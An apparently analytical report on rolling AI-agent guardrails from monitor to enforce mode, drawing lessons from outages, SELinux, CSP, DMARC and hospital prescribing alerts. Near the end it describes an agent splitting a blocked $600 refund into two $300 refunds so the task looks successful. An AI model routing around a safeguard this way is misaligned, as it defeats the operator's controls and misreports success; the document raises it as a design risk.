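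Of the three changes, one logged, one collected data and one disabled a test tool. None was supposed to block anything, so an operator should stage moves into monitor or off mode as well as into enforcement. The post-mortems don't show how often such changes go wrong, since companies rarely write about the ones that work. In the 60 days around the 2019 outage, Cloudflare handled 476 change requests for its firewall rules.

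### Rehearsing demotion

The company with the customer-service agent should practise demotion before it enforces anything:

1. In a test copy, enforce the policy and check that it denies a refund to a dummy account.
2. Demote the policy and check that the same refund goes through.
3. Enforce again, switch the check off completely, and repeat the refund.
4. Ask an employee who didn't build the guardrail to do all this from written instructions, without the usual login, and time it.

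Switching back to monitor mode is enough when the guardrail denies the wrong calls. If it is slow or crashing, the operator may have to switch it off, because monitor mode still runs it. Cloudflare's 2019 rule caused an outage in a mode that only logged. AWS describes settings that turn a feature on or off without a new software release as a simple way to back out of a bad deployment. That is usually true, but Cloudflare's December 2025 outage is a reason to test the switch on every kind of rule it might have to disable.

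The fourth step addresses a delay Cloudflare had in 2019 and in both of its late 2025 outages, when its own security controls kept staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup logins for 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 employees.

In AgentCore, the operator should switch just the faulty policy to log-only mode, because switching the whole engine would also stop it from enforcing the $500 refund limit.

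### Stages for the customer-service agent

The earlier cost comparison favoured running the detector in enforce mode for payments and account changes and leaving it in monitor mode for order lookups. The rollout below ends with that setup and assumes that employees can generate about 200 realistic payments and account changes a day on test accounts.

| Stage | Where the detector enforces | Calls per day | Share of customer calls | Minimum wait | Stop when one day's false denials reach |
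| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | Test accounts | 200 | None | 1 day | 7 |
| Half of payments | Payments for half of customers | 250 | 2.5% | 1 day | 8 |
| Half of changes | All payments, and changes for half of customers | 1,250 | 12.5% | 1 day | 24 |
| Full | All payments and changes | 2,000 | 20% | 7 days | 34 |

Starting with payments matters because they account for most of the harm. Enforcing on half of them saves about $3,600 a day, while enforcing on the same number of calls picked at random from all traffic would save about $220 and cause just as many false denials.

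The company should assign each customer, rather than each call, to a group so that a customer isn't treated differently from one minute to the next. This also stops a fraudster who keeps using the same account from repeating a request until it lands outside the enforced group.

The wait between stages should require a minimum amount of traffic as well as time. Amazon typically waits at least an hour after deploying to the first machine and 12 hours after the first group of regions, according to its own description, quoted by the software company Graphite. Teams can also require a minimum number of relevant requests, such as 100. At the half-of-payments stage, requiring 200 payments would keep a quiet Sunday from counting as a full day.

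If the detector's false denial rate is 1%, as monitoring suggested, each stop limit will be reached by chance on fewer than one day in 200. The limits only work if staff label every denial, which is feasible because even the full stage produces fewer than 35 denials a day when the detector works normally.

The next table gives the number of false denials in each stage. The last two columns assume that a fault appears only under enforcement, that calls are spread evenly over the day, and that staff take an hour to label a denial and demote the policy. Repeated denials of the same request count once.

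| Stage | Whole stage, no fault | Before demotion, if 10% of harmless calls are denied | Before demotion, if every call is denied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Half of payments | 2 or 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Half of changes | 12 | 29 | 76 |
| Full | 139 | 42 | 117 |

When enforcement covers half of payments, for example, a 10% false denial rate means about one false denial an hour. The eighth comes after nearly eight hours, and one more follows while staff respond, bringing the total to nine. If the company had gone straight to full enforcement, the same fault would have caused 42 false denials.

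That difference is modest because the stop condition prevents most of the false denials, with or without staging. Staging matters more when nobody responds. If the fault began at 6 p.m. on a Friday and staff didn't notice it until 9 a.m. on Monday, it would cause about 65 false denials in the half-of-payments stage and about 520 at full enforcement.

Small faults are hard to detect in small stages. If the false denial rate doubled to 2%, the stage covering half of payments would reach its limit on only about one day in eight. The full stage would do so on most days, which is why it has the longest wait.

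After seven days of full enforcement without a stop, the company can consider strict mode for payments. Lowering the threshold would save about $330 a day but raise false denials on payments from about 5 a day to about 40. The gain is so small that there is no reason to hurry, and the company should again start with half of customers. Failing closed and removing overrides each need a separate trial. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to partial rollouts, strongly advises running only one trial at a time, partly because overlapping trials contaminate each other's results.

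### What to watch

| Measure | When it usually reveals trouble | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latency and errors | Minutes | Can look normal while the verdicts are wrong |
| Repeated denials of one request | Minutes | Also rise when an attacker keeps trying |
| Override requests | Hours | People have to know that they can ask |
| Task completion | Hours or days | Too noisy in a small stage |
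| Support contacts | Days | Some customers leave without complaining |

Task completion is the measure closest to what the company cares about, but it can miss a problem early on. Suppose agents normally complete 90% of tasks that involve a payment, and each includes one payment. With 250 of these tasks in each half of the customers, a difference of up to about five percentage points could be due to chance. A 10% false denial rate would lower completion by only about two points if agents recovered from 80% of the denials, so counting the denials labelled as false would reveal the problem sooner.

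The company also has to report the enforced group separately. Google gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. When enforcement covers half of payments, a 10% false denial rate would affect only 0.25% of the agent's calls and would barely show on a chart of all traffic.

Operators should compare customers in the enforced group with customers outside it during the same hours. Comparing Monday's enforcement with Sunday's monitoring would mix the effects of the guardrail and the weekday. Google recommends choosing a few measures, a dozen at most, because each needs a definition of acceptable behaviour, and a poorly chosen definition raises false alarms until operators ignore them.

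Errors and latency can automatically trigger a switch back to a less strict mode. Automating the switch is riskier when the trigger is a rise in denials or complaints, because a fraudster who could cause that rise could switch the guardrail off. If enforcement stops for payments, the company could send flagged requests to an employee, as it could during monitoring, instead of letting them all through.

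### Tasks in progress

Changing the mode during a task can leave the work half done. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's order before enforcement begins and the guardrail then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money.

For a planned promotion, tasks already under way should finish under the old mode. The company can run two copies of the gateway, one monitoring and one enforcing, and send each new task to one of them. This matches Google's advice to keep each unit of work in the same group throughout. Google also advises making the trial last at least as long as one unit. A one-day stage is long enough for refund conversations that take minutes, but too short for a coding agent that works on a task for three days.

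Demotion should apply immediately to tasks already running. It won't fix those that have had a false denial, because the agent may have given up or told the customer that no refund is possible. Staff need a list of every task with a denial since the fault began, so they can finish the work or contact the customer.

A fault at Microsoft shows how long such repairs can take. On 13 January 2023, a bad detection update made a rule in its Defender security software delete shortcuts to programs. Customers who had the rule in audit mode lost nothing. Those in block mode needed a corrected update and then a separate recovery procedure, because the update didn't restore the deleted files (Woodgate, 2023, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*). Microsoft had advised customers to move the rule to audit mode in the meantime. Ten days after the fault, version 5.0 of Microsoft's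 recovery script could recreate start-menu links for only some of the affected programs.

### When to enforce at once

The stages that enforce on half of payments and half of changes delay full enforcement by two days. The employee stage needn't add any delay, since it can run during the last day of monitoring. In those two days, the company forgoes about $6,200 in savings, mostly from unprotected payments. If an employee has to approve the flagged payments in the unprotected half, about five a day, the forgone savings fall to about $2,600.

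The benefit of staging is harder to estimate in dollars. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by Waze, the navigation app, that partial rollouts can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, but the article promotes a tool for such rollouts. In the running example, false denials alone wouldn't justify the delay, because even 117 of them cost only $234 at $2 each. Staging is worthwhile as protection against an outage that stops the agent altogether or a fault that nobody notices for days.

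Delaying full enforcement loses more money during an attack. Suppose fraudsters find a trick and harmful payments rise from 5 a day to 50, costing $80,000 a day. Enforcing on only half of payments for a full day would then let through about $36,000 that full enforcement could have stopped, compared with about $1,500 for an hour.

An hour is too short to measure false denials, since it covers only about ten payments, but it would probably have been long enough to expose all three outages. In both Cloudflare cases, alerts went off three minutes after the faulty change, and CrowdStrike's update crashed a machine the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of notification. During an attack, the company should usually shorten the stages to minutes or an hour rather than skip them.

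Enforcing everywhere at once makes sense when even an hour of harm would be worse than breaking the service, such as when an agent is publishing customer records. The safest emergency rule denies only a single tool or type of request. It should apply to tasks already under way, because one of them may be causing the damage. Even in an emergency, the operator has a minute to test the rule with one forbidden and one permitted call.

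Speed matters in security. In May 2019, Cloudflare quickly released a firewall rule against a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and attempts to exploit it rose sharply soon after the flaw was announced. But routine changes tend to take the fast route too. The rule that caused the outage two months later was a minor, non-emergency change, CrowdStrike's update was part of regular operations, and Cloudflare's test tool wasn't affecting customers when engineers disabled it. Cloudflare now calls near-instant changes "rarely necessary". A company that keeps an emergency route should require a named person to declare the emergency and record the reason.

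### Exceptions and emergency rules that expire

Emergency rules are easy to forget once the attack is over. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* reports that rules from past incidents were blocking people during ordinary browsing. The rules wrongly blocked only 3 or 4 requests in every 100,000, and GitHub learned of the problem from complaints on social media. Its engineers had to trace requests through several layers of infrastructure to find the rules responsible. GitHub now plans to treat emergency rules as temporary by default and to require a documented decision to make one permanent.

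When an emergency rule expires, it should drop to monitor mode instead of disappearing, so that operators can still see in the log whether the attack continues. The rule's owner should get a warning the day before it expires. The system should also record which rule caused each denial, which would have spared GitHub much of its search for the rule responsible.

Exceptions to a rule need an end date, because a forgotten one leaves a permanent gap. An exception is still often better than moving the whole rule back to a weaker mode. When Defender rules move from audit to block, Microsoft recommends excluding the affected files or programs rather than switching a rule off or back to audit, because the rule keeps protecting everything else. It also suggests enforcing the rule with the fewest logged events first. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, similarly advises starting with one test group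 and refining the exclusions there, but it recommends returning rules that still cause problems to audit mode.

Suppose the $500 limit is denying refunds to customers whom the shop overcharged. A sensible exception would cover only refunds that correct a recorded billing error, up to the amount of the error. It would expire automatically after 14 days, and extending it would require a new decision. The request for the exception should name an owner and a replacement, such as a rewritten rule. The shop should also count how often agents use the exception, because a sudden rise could mean that someone has learned to pass off other refunds as billing errors.

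In AgentCore, the way the limit is written determines where the exception goes. If a permit policy allows refunds under $500, a second, temporary permit policy can allow the corrections. If a forbid policy bans larger refunds, the administrator has to write the exception and its end date into that policy, because forbid policies override permit policies.

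## What phased enforcement achieved in computer security

Security engineers have used graded modes for more than two decades, so there is a record of how often controls actually get from monitoring to enforcement. Three cases are especially useful. SELinux restricts what programs on a Linux computer may do. Content Security Policy (CSP) limits which scripts a web page may run. DMARC tells mail servers what to do with messages that forge a sender's address. Their modes correspond roughly to those of a guardrail:

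| Control | Off | Monitor | Enforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SELinux | Disabled | Permissive | Enforcing |
| CSP | No policy | Report-only | Enforced policy |
| DMARC | No record | None | Quarantine, or the stricter reject |

Android phones went from permissive to fully enforcing in about 16 months, and most US federal domains reached DMARC's strictest setting within a year of being ordered to. Where owners had no deadline, about half of the domains with a DMARC record still don't enforce it.

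### How SELinux turns denials into rules

The US National Security Agency developed SELinux, which became part of Linux in August 2003, according to *Working with SELinux on Android*, a guide from the Android-based operating system project LineageOS. An SELinux policy gives every process and file a label, and lists what processes with one label may do to objects with another. Any other access is a violation, which SELinux logs and denies in enforcing mode but only logs in permissive mode.

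Each log entry records the label of the process, the label and type of the object, and the attempted access. The tool audit2allow converts these entries into rules that permit the same access, which can greatly speed up development, according to *Validating SELinux*. But the tool can't determine whether a program should have that access. If an intruder was reading password files while the system was permissive, audit2allow would generate a rule that lets the intruder continue, so somebody has to review each proposed rule. Using the same method on the refund agent without that review would turn every decision flip into an exception, including the 18 harmful ones each day.

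An administrator whose software breaks under enforcement has several ways to respond:

- correct the label, if a file has the wrong one
- add a rule that permits the access
- make that one program permissive and keep enforcing on everything else
- switch the whole machine to permissive, or disable SELinux

The first three leave the rest of the machine protected. The last one is tempting because one command makes the whole machine permissive and gets the software working again. It is hard to know how many administrators of ordinary servers choose it, because outsiders can't check a server's SELinux mode the way they can look up a website's CSP or a domain's DMARC policy.

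### How Android reached full enforcement

Android's progress is well documented because it followed public releases. The dates up to October 2013 come from a timeline by Smalley (2014), who presented the project that brought SELinux to Android.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| April 2013 | Samsung ships the first phone with SELinux, the Galaxy S4, in permissive mode |
| July 2013 | Android 4.3 includes SELinux in permissive mode |
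| October 2013 | An update from Samsung switches the Galaxy S4 to enforcing, and Android 4.4 enforces on a few crucial processes |
| November 2014 | Android 5.0 enforces on everything |

Android 4.4 enforced SELinux policy on four groups of processes, including the one that installs apps, and Android 5.0 enforced it on more than 60. According to the Android Open Source Project, engineers could extend enforcement gradually because SELinux has a permissive mode for individual groups, which let them develop the policy for a new service while the rest of the phone stayed protected. AgentCore allows the same approach because each policy has its own mode.

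From Android 5.0 on, Google's compatibility tests required enforcing mode. Google does not support permissive mode on phones sold to the public, so phone owners never had to choose a mode. The people who wrote the policy could also solve most problems once for everyone, because the same system programs run on millions of phones. The timeline can't show whether requiring the test or writing the policy centrally mattered more, and it records adoption rather than attacks prevented.

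Enforcing mode also protects little if the policy is loose. Ezurio's *Android Security Part 3*, a guide from a maker of wireless hardware, warns about "unconfined" policies, which prohibit only a few things and serve as a stopgap during development. In enforcing mode, such a policy can hide violations that a tighter policy in permissive mode would log, so operators can know less about the system even though its status is "enforcing".

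### Content Security Policy and the easily bypassed rule

Content Security Policy (CSP) protects against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to include malicious code in one of its pages, for instance through a comment field. Visitors' browsers then run the code as if it came from the site's own developers. With CSP, the site sends a policy along with each page, often a list of domains from which the page may load scripts. The browser blocks any script the policy doesn't allow.

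In report-only mode, the browser still runs a script that violates the policy, but it can send the site a report. A site can send an enforced policy and a report-only policy with the same page, which lets it test a stricter version while the old one still protects visitors.

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google, 2016) examined whether the Content Security Policies (CSPs) in use would stop an attack. It drew on a search index of about 100 billion pages and found that an attacker could bypass 94.72% of distinct policies. The study covered about 1.7 million hosts but counted each policy once, however many sites used it, so 94.72% isn't the share of sites at risk. The result assumes that a site has a flaw that lets an attacker insert code, which is fair because CSP is meant to limit the damage from such flaws.

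The lists of permitted domains alone made 75.81% of policies bypassable, according to HITB's *We Broke all CSPs and You Won't Believe What Happened Next!* (2017), a talk on the same research. A list is weak if it includes a domain that hosts scripts for many users, because one of those scripts may run whatever instructions a page passes to it. An attacker can use such a script to run malicious code from a permitted source.

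Lists can also become unsafe without anyone editing them. *Complex Security Policy*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, used old copies of web pages in the Internet Archive to track CSP on 10,000 highly ranked domains. It found that some seemingly secure lists were open to attack because they included domains that had expired or contained a typo, which an attacker can register and use to serve scripts.

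Report-only mode wouldn't reveal these weaknesses, because a script from a permitted domain doesn't trigger a report. It reports only what the policy would block, and most of that may be the site's own scripts. Developers have a reason to add domains until the reports stop, and each new domain gives an attacker another place to look for a bypass. Roth and colleagues document that site operators struggled for a long time to roll out CSP, but neither study measured how many weak lists arose this way. A guardrail with the same weakness could also log few or no violations, but planted harmful calls would expose it.

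The Google team's remedy was to approve scripts by a random one-time code instead of by where they come from. The server attaches the code to each script that the developers intended to include, and the browser ignores scripts without it. The strict-dynamic option lets approved scripts load others they need. The 2016 count can't show how many sites have made this change, and neither it nor Roth and colleagues' historical study gives the share of sites that CSP protects in 2026.

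### How DMARC handles forged mail

Suppose a criminal emails an invoice that appears to come from a shop's domain. The receiving mail server looks up the shop's DMARC record and makes two checks. SPF tests whether the shop has authorized the server that sent the message, and DKIM tests for a valid cryptographic signature. The message passes DMARC if either check succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the visible "From" line.

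In its policy, the shop states what it would like to happen if the message fails. "None" expresses no preference, "quarantine" asks for the message to be treated as suspicious, which usually means it goes to the spam folder, and "reject" asks the receiving server to refuse it. Receiving servers can also send the shop regular summaries of who is using its domain, the equivalent of a monitoring log.

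Legitimate messages can also fail. Many organizations forget about an old server or an outside company that sends mail for them, and mailing lists can break both checks when they forward messages. If a receiving server rejects a forwarded message, the list's software may treat the subscriber's address as invalid and unsubscribe them. The subscriber then loses all mail from the list because of someone else's DMARC policy.

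*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the revised standard, advises against "reject" for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. Under the standard, owners who still want "reject" should first spend at least a month at "none" and an equally long period at "quarantine", and compare the results. Finding every legitimate sender may take many months.

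The receiving server makes the final decision. The standard forbids it from rejecting a message solely because the sender's policy is "reject", and tells it to quarantine the message if it has no other evidence. Herr and Levine acknowledge that few mail operators take such precautions and that servers frequently reject legitimate messages from mailing lists.

Email also has an alternative to failing open or closed. If a receiving server can't look up the policy because of a temporary fault, it can have the sending server try again later. A refund could likewise wait while a guardrail recovers.

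### How many domains stay at none

The share of domains at "none" depends heavily on which domains someone counts:

| Count | Domains covered | Have a DMARC record | Of those, not enforcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | 1.8 million most popular | 52% | 56% |
| Berezin, 2026 | 1 million most popular | about 46% | 53% |
| Palisade, August 2026 | 100,000 most popular | 58% | 36% |
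| French maritime sector, March 2026 | 129 organizations | 71% | 44% |

The figures come from EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), an analysis by Berezin (also published by Internet Society Pulse), Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026), and *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026). EasyDMARC and Palisade sell DMARC services and have an interest in showing a problem, but anyone can check the underlying records. Berezin counts a domain as not enforcing if its policy is "none" or if it requests quarantine or rejection for only a percentage of messages. The other three rows count only "none".

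The most popular domains enforce DMARC more often, perhaps because criminals imitate them more or because their owners have more staff. Unpopular domains mostly have no DMARC record. DMARCguard's *DMARC Enforcement Gap* cites a crawl of 73.3 million domains, in which 14.9% had a record and 2.5% were set to "reject".

Many domains with a policy of "none" are effectively in off mode, because the policy blocks nothing and their owners receive no reports. The standard defines monitoring mode as a policy of "none" with reports sent to the domain's owner. The most common record in Berezin's data, on 58,064 domains, contains only a version number and "none", with no address for reports. Another 32,682 domains have the same record without the final semicolon. Together, these domains make up more than a third of those that don't enforce.

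Enforcement has still grown substantially. Among the million most popular websites in 2017, about 80% of mail-handling domains with DMARC were at "none" and roughly 9,000 enforced a policy, based on figures in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018). Berezin's count implies about 215,000 enforcing domains in 2026. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022), a larger survey of registered domains, found that 50% of domains with a DMARC record were at "none". The samples differ too much to give an exact trend, but they suggest that the share at "none" fell sharply at first and has changed less since.

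None of these counts follows individual domains, so they can't show what share of owners who begin at "none" eventually enforce. In Berezin's data, the enforced share fell by 0.44 percentage points over 30 days. About 4,300 new records at "none" would have produced the same drop without any change to existing records, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that owners relaxed their policies.

### A deadline for reject

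In October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to adopt DMARC. CISA's *BOD 18-01* gives the text of the order and its deadlines:

1. Within 30 days, each agency had to submit a plan.
2. Within 90 days, its domains needed a policy of at least "none" and an address to receive reports.
3. Within one year, they needed a policy of "reject".

Agencies also had to report their progress every 30 days until they finished, and the department scanned their domains to verify it. CISA describes "none" as a temporary setting that is meaningful only with reporting.

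Two security companies counted the results:

| Count | October 2017 | October 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agari: federal domains with DMARC | about 18% | 85% |
| Agari: federal domains at "reject" | under 10% | at least 74% |
| Proofpoint: federal domains with DMARC | 20% | 74% |
| Proofpoint: federal domains that complied with the order | not given | 60.5% |

*Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (Fortra, 2018) contains Agari's figures, and *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* (Proofpoint) contains the others. The two counts differ by 11 percentage points on the share of domains with a record, probably because they cover different sets of domains. In both, adoption roughly quadrupled in a year. At least 87% of the domains with a record in Agari's count had reached "reject". In Berezin's count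 of popular domains, 47% of those with a record enforce, even though that count includes "quarantine" and is about eight years more recent.

Adoption started to rise well before January 2018, when the order first required domains to have a record. Agari had measured adoption at 34% by November 2017 and 47% by December, according to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*.

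The evidence is observational, since no comparable group of agencies was exempt from the order. General growth in DMARC is unlikely to explain the change, because among EasyDMARC's 1.8 million domains, the share with a DMARC record took three years to rise from 29% to 52%. The deadlines came together with plans, monthly reports and outside scans, so it is much harder to tell which part of the order mattered most. Many of the domains may also have been easy cases, because a domain that never sends mail can move to "reject" without losing any. The counts measure adoption of the policy, not how many forgeries it stopped or how much legitimate mail it blocked.

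Advice seems to achieve less than an order, though the evidence is thin. Chile's government has published voluntary guidance on DMARC since January 2024, and *The Coverage Gap* (2026) puts adoption across Chilean government and related domains at about 12%. But that estimate draws on a 2024 study, so the guidance may have had only a few months to take effect.

Incentives could explain why so many owners stop at "none" when they are free to choose. If a shop enforces DMARC and loses legitimate invoices, its own staff hear about it. If it stays at "none", the people who receive forged invoices bear much of the harm. Under the earlier cost rule, the shop bears all the harm from a false denial but only part of the harm from a miss. A government that answers for both agencies and citizens has more reason to count both kinds of harm. A customer-service team may face the same imbalance if it receives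 the complaints about blocked refunds while another department pays for the fraud.

### A requirement that none could satisfy

Google and Yahoo announced rules for bulk senders in 2023 and introduced them in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025. According to Valimail, another company that sells DMARC services, senders can satisfy these rules with a policy of "none". Berezin sees a clear jump in the number of published records after the Google and Yahoo rules, and concludes that much of the internet then stopped at the required minimum.

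Both the US government and the mailbox providers therefore got roughly what they asked for. The federal order told agencies to reach "reject", and most of their domains did. The providers asked only for a record, and many owners evidently settled for one without a reporting address, which the federal order had required from the start. The comparison is imperfect because the providers' rules apply to a far more varied group of senders who don't report to a common authority. It still suggests that a company's deadline should name the mode a policy must reach, since a deadline to "deploy the guardrail" could leave hundreds of agents in monitor mode.

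The standard's defaults don't encourage enforcement either. If a record lists an address for reports but contains no valid policy, receiving servers treat the policy as "none". Android 5.0 phones, by contrast, shipped with enforcement on. But that default wasn't the only reason Android succeeded. Google could work out which files a system program needs, whereas no mail provider can work out which outside companies a shop has hired to send its newsletters. A default of "reject" would have blocked many of those newsletters on the first day.

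### Why the standard dropped percentage rollout

The older version of DMARC included a setting, "pct", for gradual enforcement. A domain owner could ask receiving servers to apply "reject" to only 10% of the messages that failed, and raise the percentage later. The revised standard of May 2026 removed the setting. Herr and Levine explain that receiving servers usually applied it inaccurately unless the value was 0 or 100, and that the errors varied widely between implementations. An owner who chose 10% could have had much more or much less of their failing mail rejected.

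The value 0 turned out to have an unintended use. Some mailing lists and mail providers took it as a signal to rewrite the "From" line so that forwarded messages would pass. An owner could compare reports from before and after switching to 0 to work out how much mail travelled through services that didn't rewrite the line.

The new standard keeps that function as a test flag. With the flag on, publishing "reject" requests "quarantine", and publishing "quarantine" requests "none". The standard also instructs servers to ignore settings they don't recognize. If an old record still specifies "reject" for 10% of messages, a server that implements only the new version should therefore apply "reject" to all of them. Owners partway through a gradual rollout need to check their records.

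The failure of "pct" isn't an argument against gradual rollout in general, because thousands of independent mail operators had to do the sampling and the domain owner couldn't control how they did it. A company that runs its own gateway can assign each customer to a group and check that the assignment works. If a vendor handles enforcement on a percentage of traffic, the company should verify that percentage with test requests before trusting it.

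### What a DMARC pass does not prove

DMARC stops only forgeries that use the exact domain of the supposed sender. A criminal can register a similar-looking domain, give it a valid DMARC record and pass every check. The standard also doesn't cover the sender's display name, so a message can show a bank's name next to an unrelated address.

*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) compared phishing and clean messages sent to companies in January 2020. It found that 10.4% of the phishing messages and fewer than half of the clean ones passed DMARC. A company that rejected every message without a pass would have blocked most of its legitimate mail, and trusting every message with a pass would have let some phishing through. The results were similar in October 2020 and January 2021. More domains have adopted DMARC since then, so both figures may have changed.

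CSP and DMARC can therefore give false assurance in different ways. Most of the CSP policies that the Google team examined failed against the attack they were meant to stop. An enforced DMARC policy can work as intended and still give false assurance if a company treats a pass as proof that a message is safe. These studies tested policies and messages rather than people's beliefs about them, so they don't show how many operators were misled. A guardrail's status page would be less likely to mislead if, next to the word "enforce", it showed the rule's scope and the rule's latest test result on planted harmful calls.

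### Where the comparison with agents fails

The evidence on deadlines is about how organizations behave, so it may well apply to companies that run agents. The technical lessons are harder to transfer.

All three controls mostly apply fixed rules, so their logs preview enforcement more exactly than a detector's log does.

The software these controls govern is also more predictable than an AI agent. A system program on a phone opens much the same files every day, so a few months in permissive mode can reveal most of what it needs. An AI customer-service agent receives new requests every day and chooses its own steps, so a month without problems is weaker evidence about the next one.

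Above all, a blocked script doesn't run, and a program that SELinux stops usually returns an error or crashes, which makes the problem easy to notice. An AI agent, by contrast, may look for another route. If it can't issue a $600 refund, it may try two refunds of $300, and the task will look like a success.

People can find such routes for their software too, but it takes them longer. After large mail providers began to publish "reject", the developers of mailing-list software started replacing the author's address with the list's address or a modified version of the author's, so messages would pass. According to Herr and Levine, all mailing-list software adopted some such workaround within ten years. Those developers were trying to deliver legitimate mail, and their workarounds became an accepted part of email. An agent can try several alternatives within one conversation, before anyone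 has judged whether they are acceptable.

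## What phased enforcement achieved in medicine and public administration

Hospitals have tested strictness more carefully than security engineers have, because they can randomly assign doctors to a milder or a stricter warning and compare what the doctors prescribe. The best-documented case in public administration is the failure of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an unlawful method to claim money from hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme is therefore a good test of whether a careful rollout can make up for a bad rule.

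### How strict a prescribing alert can be

In many hospitals, doctors enter prescriptions on a computer, and software checks each one for problems such as allergies, excessive doses and dangerous combinations. When it finds a problem, its alert can be mild or strict:

| Grade | What happens to the order | Closest guardrail setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive notice | A message appears, and the doctor can ignore it | Monitor, with a visible warning |
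| Soft stop | The doctor has to respond but can then continue | Asking the user |
| Hard stop | The order can't go through, or needs a third party's approval | Hard denial |

Some hospitals add a grade between the last two. A "nearly hard stop" blocks the order unless the doctor certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs it. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan required a password to override certain alerts (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015, *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*).

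The terms "hard stop" and "soft stop" are not standardized, and neither is "strict" for guardrails. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* classifies an alert as a hard stop if the prescriber must respond to it before continuing, which many hospitals would call a soft stop. Comparing studies therefore requires checking what each alert allowed the prescriber to do.

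### The trial that ended early

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to have bleeding complications. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) tested whether a stricter alert would stop doctors from prescribing the two drugs together.

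The trial began in August 2006 and covered 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. One group received a nearly hard stop when they ordered the combination, while the other received the usual warning from a pharmacist. A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
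| Desired responses | 111 | 20 |
| Share of alerts | 57.2% | 13.5% |

The stricter alert was about four times as effective by this measure, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the stricter group had gone without a drug they needed, the antibiotic for two of them and warfarin for the other two. The delays lasted up to three days, according to IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reported that none of the four came to harm.

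The alert worked as its designers intended in these cases, but some of the orders it stopped were for patients who needed the drug. In other cases, it led a doctor to stop warfarin by accident, according to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), which includes the trial.

At the usual warning's success rate, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses. The stricter alert produced 111, or 85 more, along with four delays, about one for every 21 extra orders that doctors dropped. By the earlier cost rule, the stricter alert was worthwhile if preventing 21 of these combinations avoided more harm than one delay caused. The trial can't show whether it did, because its main result concerns orders, not how many patients bled. With only four delays, the true share of alerts that lead to one could plausibly be anywhere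 from 0.6% to 5%.

The 57.2% probably overstates the benefit somewhat. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with certain HIV patients, so some of the dropped orders may have been appropriate. A doctor could also have reordered the drug after 10 minutes. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many doctors who dropped an order after an alert later entered it again, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A company that measures how an agent responds to denials could similarly miss later retries if it stops watching too soon.

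The ethics board at first refused to allow the trial because it considered the stricter alert so obviously effective that leaving half the clinicians with the usual warning seemed unethical. If the hospitals had installed the alert everywhere instead, more patients would have had the same delays, which might have gone unnoticed without researchers looking for them. The hospitals abandoned the stricter alert and kept the pharmacist's call, which changes fewer prescriptions but lets doctors explain their reasons.

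### Does a mandatory response help?

The same team also tested a smaller increase in strictness. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) compared an alert that required a response with a passive one. The alerts were for warfarin taken with anti-inflammatory painkillers, another combination that can cause bleeding.

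*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covers randomised trials of alerts about drugs that patients on warfarin should avoid. It reports that soft stops were not effective, while the nearly hard stop was. The drugs and comparison groups differed, so the results don't isolate the effect of strictness, but they suggest that requiring an extra click achieves little if doctors can click without thinking.

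Most studies of alerts report better prescribing, but studies with weaker designs report it more often. Among the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 50 of the 56 before-and-after or time-series studies found a benefit, compared with 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Only 11 of the 69 measured patient outcomes, so there is much less evidence that alerts improve health than that they change prescribing.

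### Hard stops that a doctor can satisfy

Some hard stops have achieved more than the one in Philadelphia, apparently with less trouble. Chemotherapy can reactivate a hepatitis B infection, so patients should be tested for it first. AHRQ cites a study in which hard stops accompanied a rise in testing from 40.2% to 99.3% and in preventive treatment from 39.2% to 95.8%. Severe flare-ups of liver disease also became less common.

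A likely reason is that the doctor can satisfy this kind of stop by ordering a test and then proceed with treatment. The warfarin alert offered no such step, so a doctor whose patient needed both drugs could only drop one or contest the alert. The agents in the FORGE tests had a similar advantage when each denial pointed to a registration step they could complete. A hard denial is easier to justify when the agent can meet the missing condition itself.

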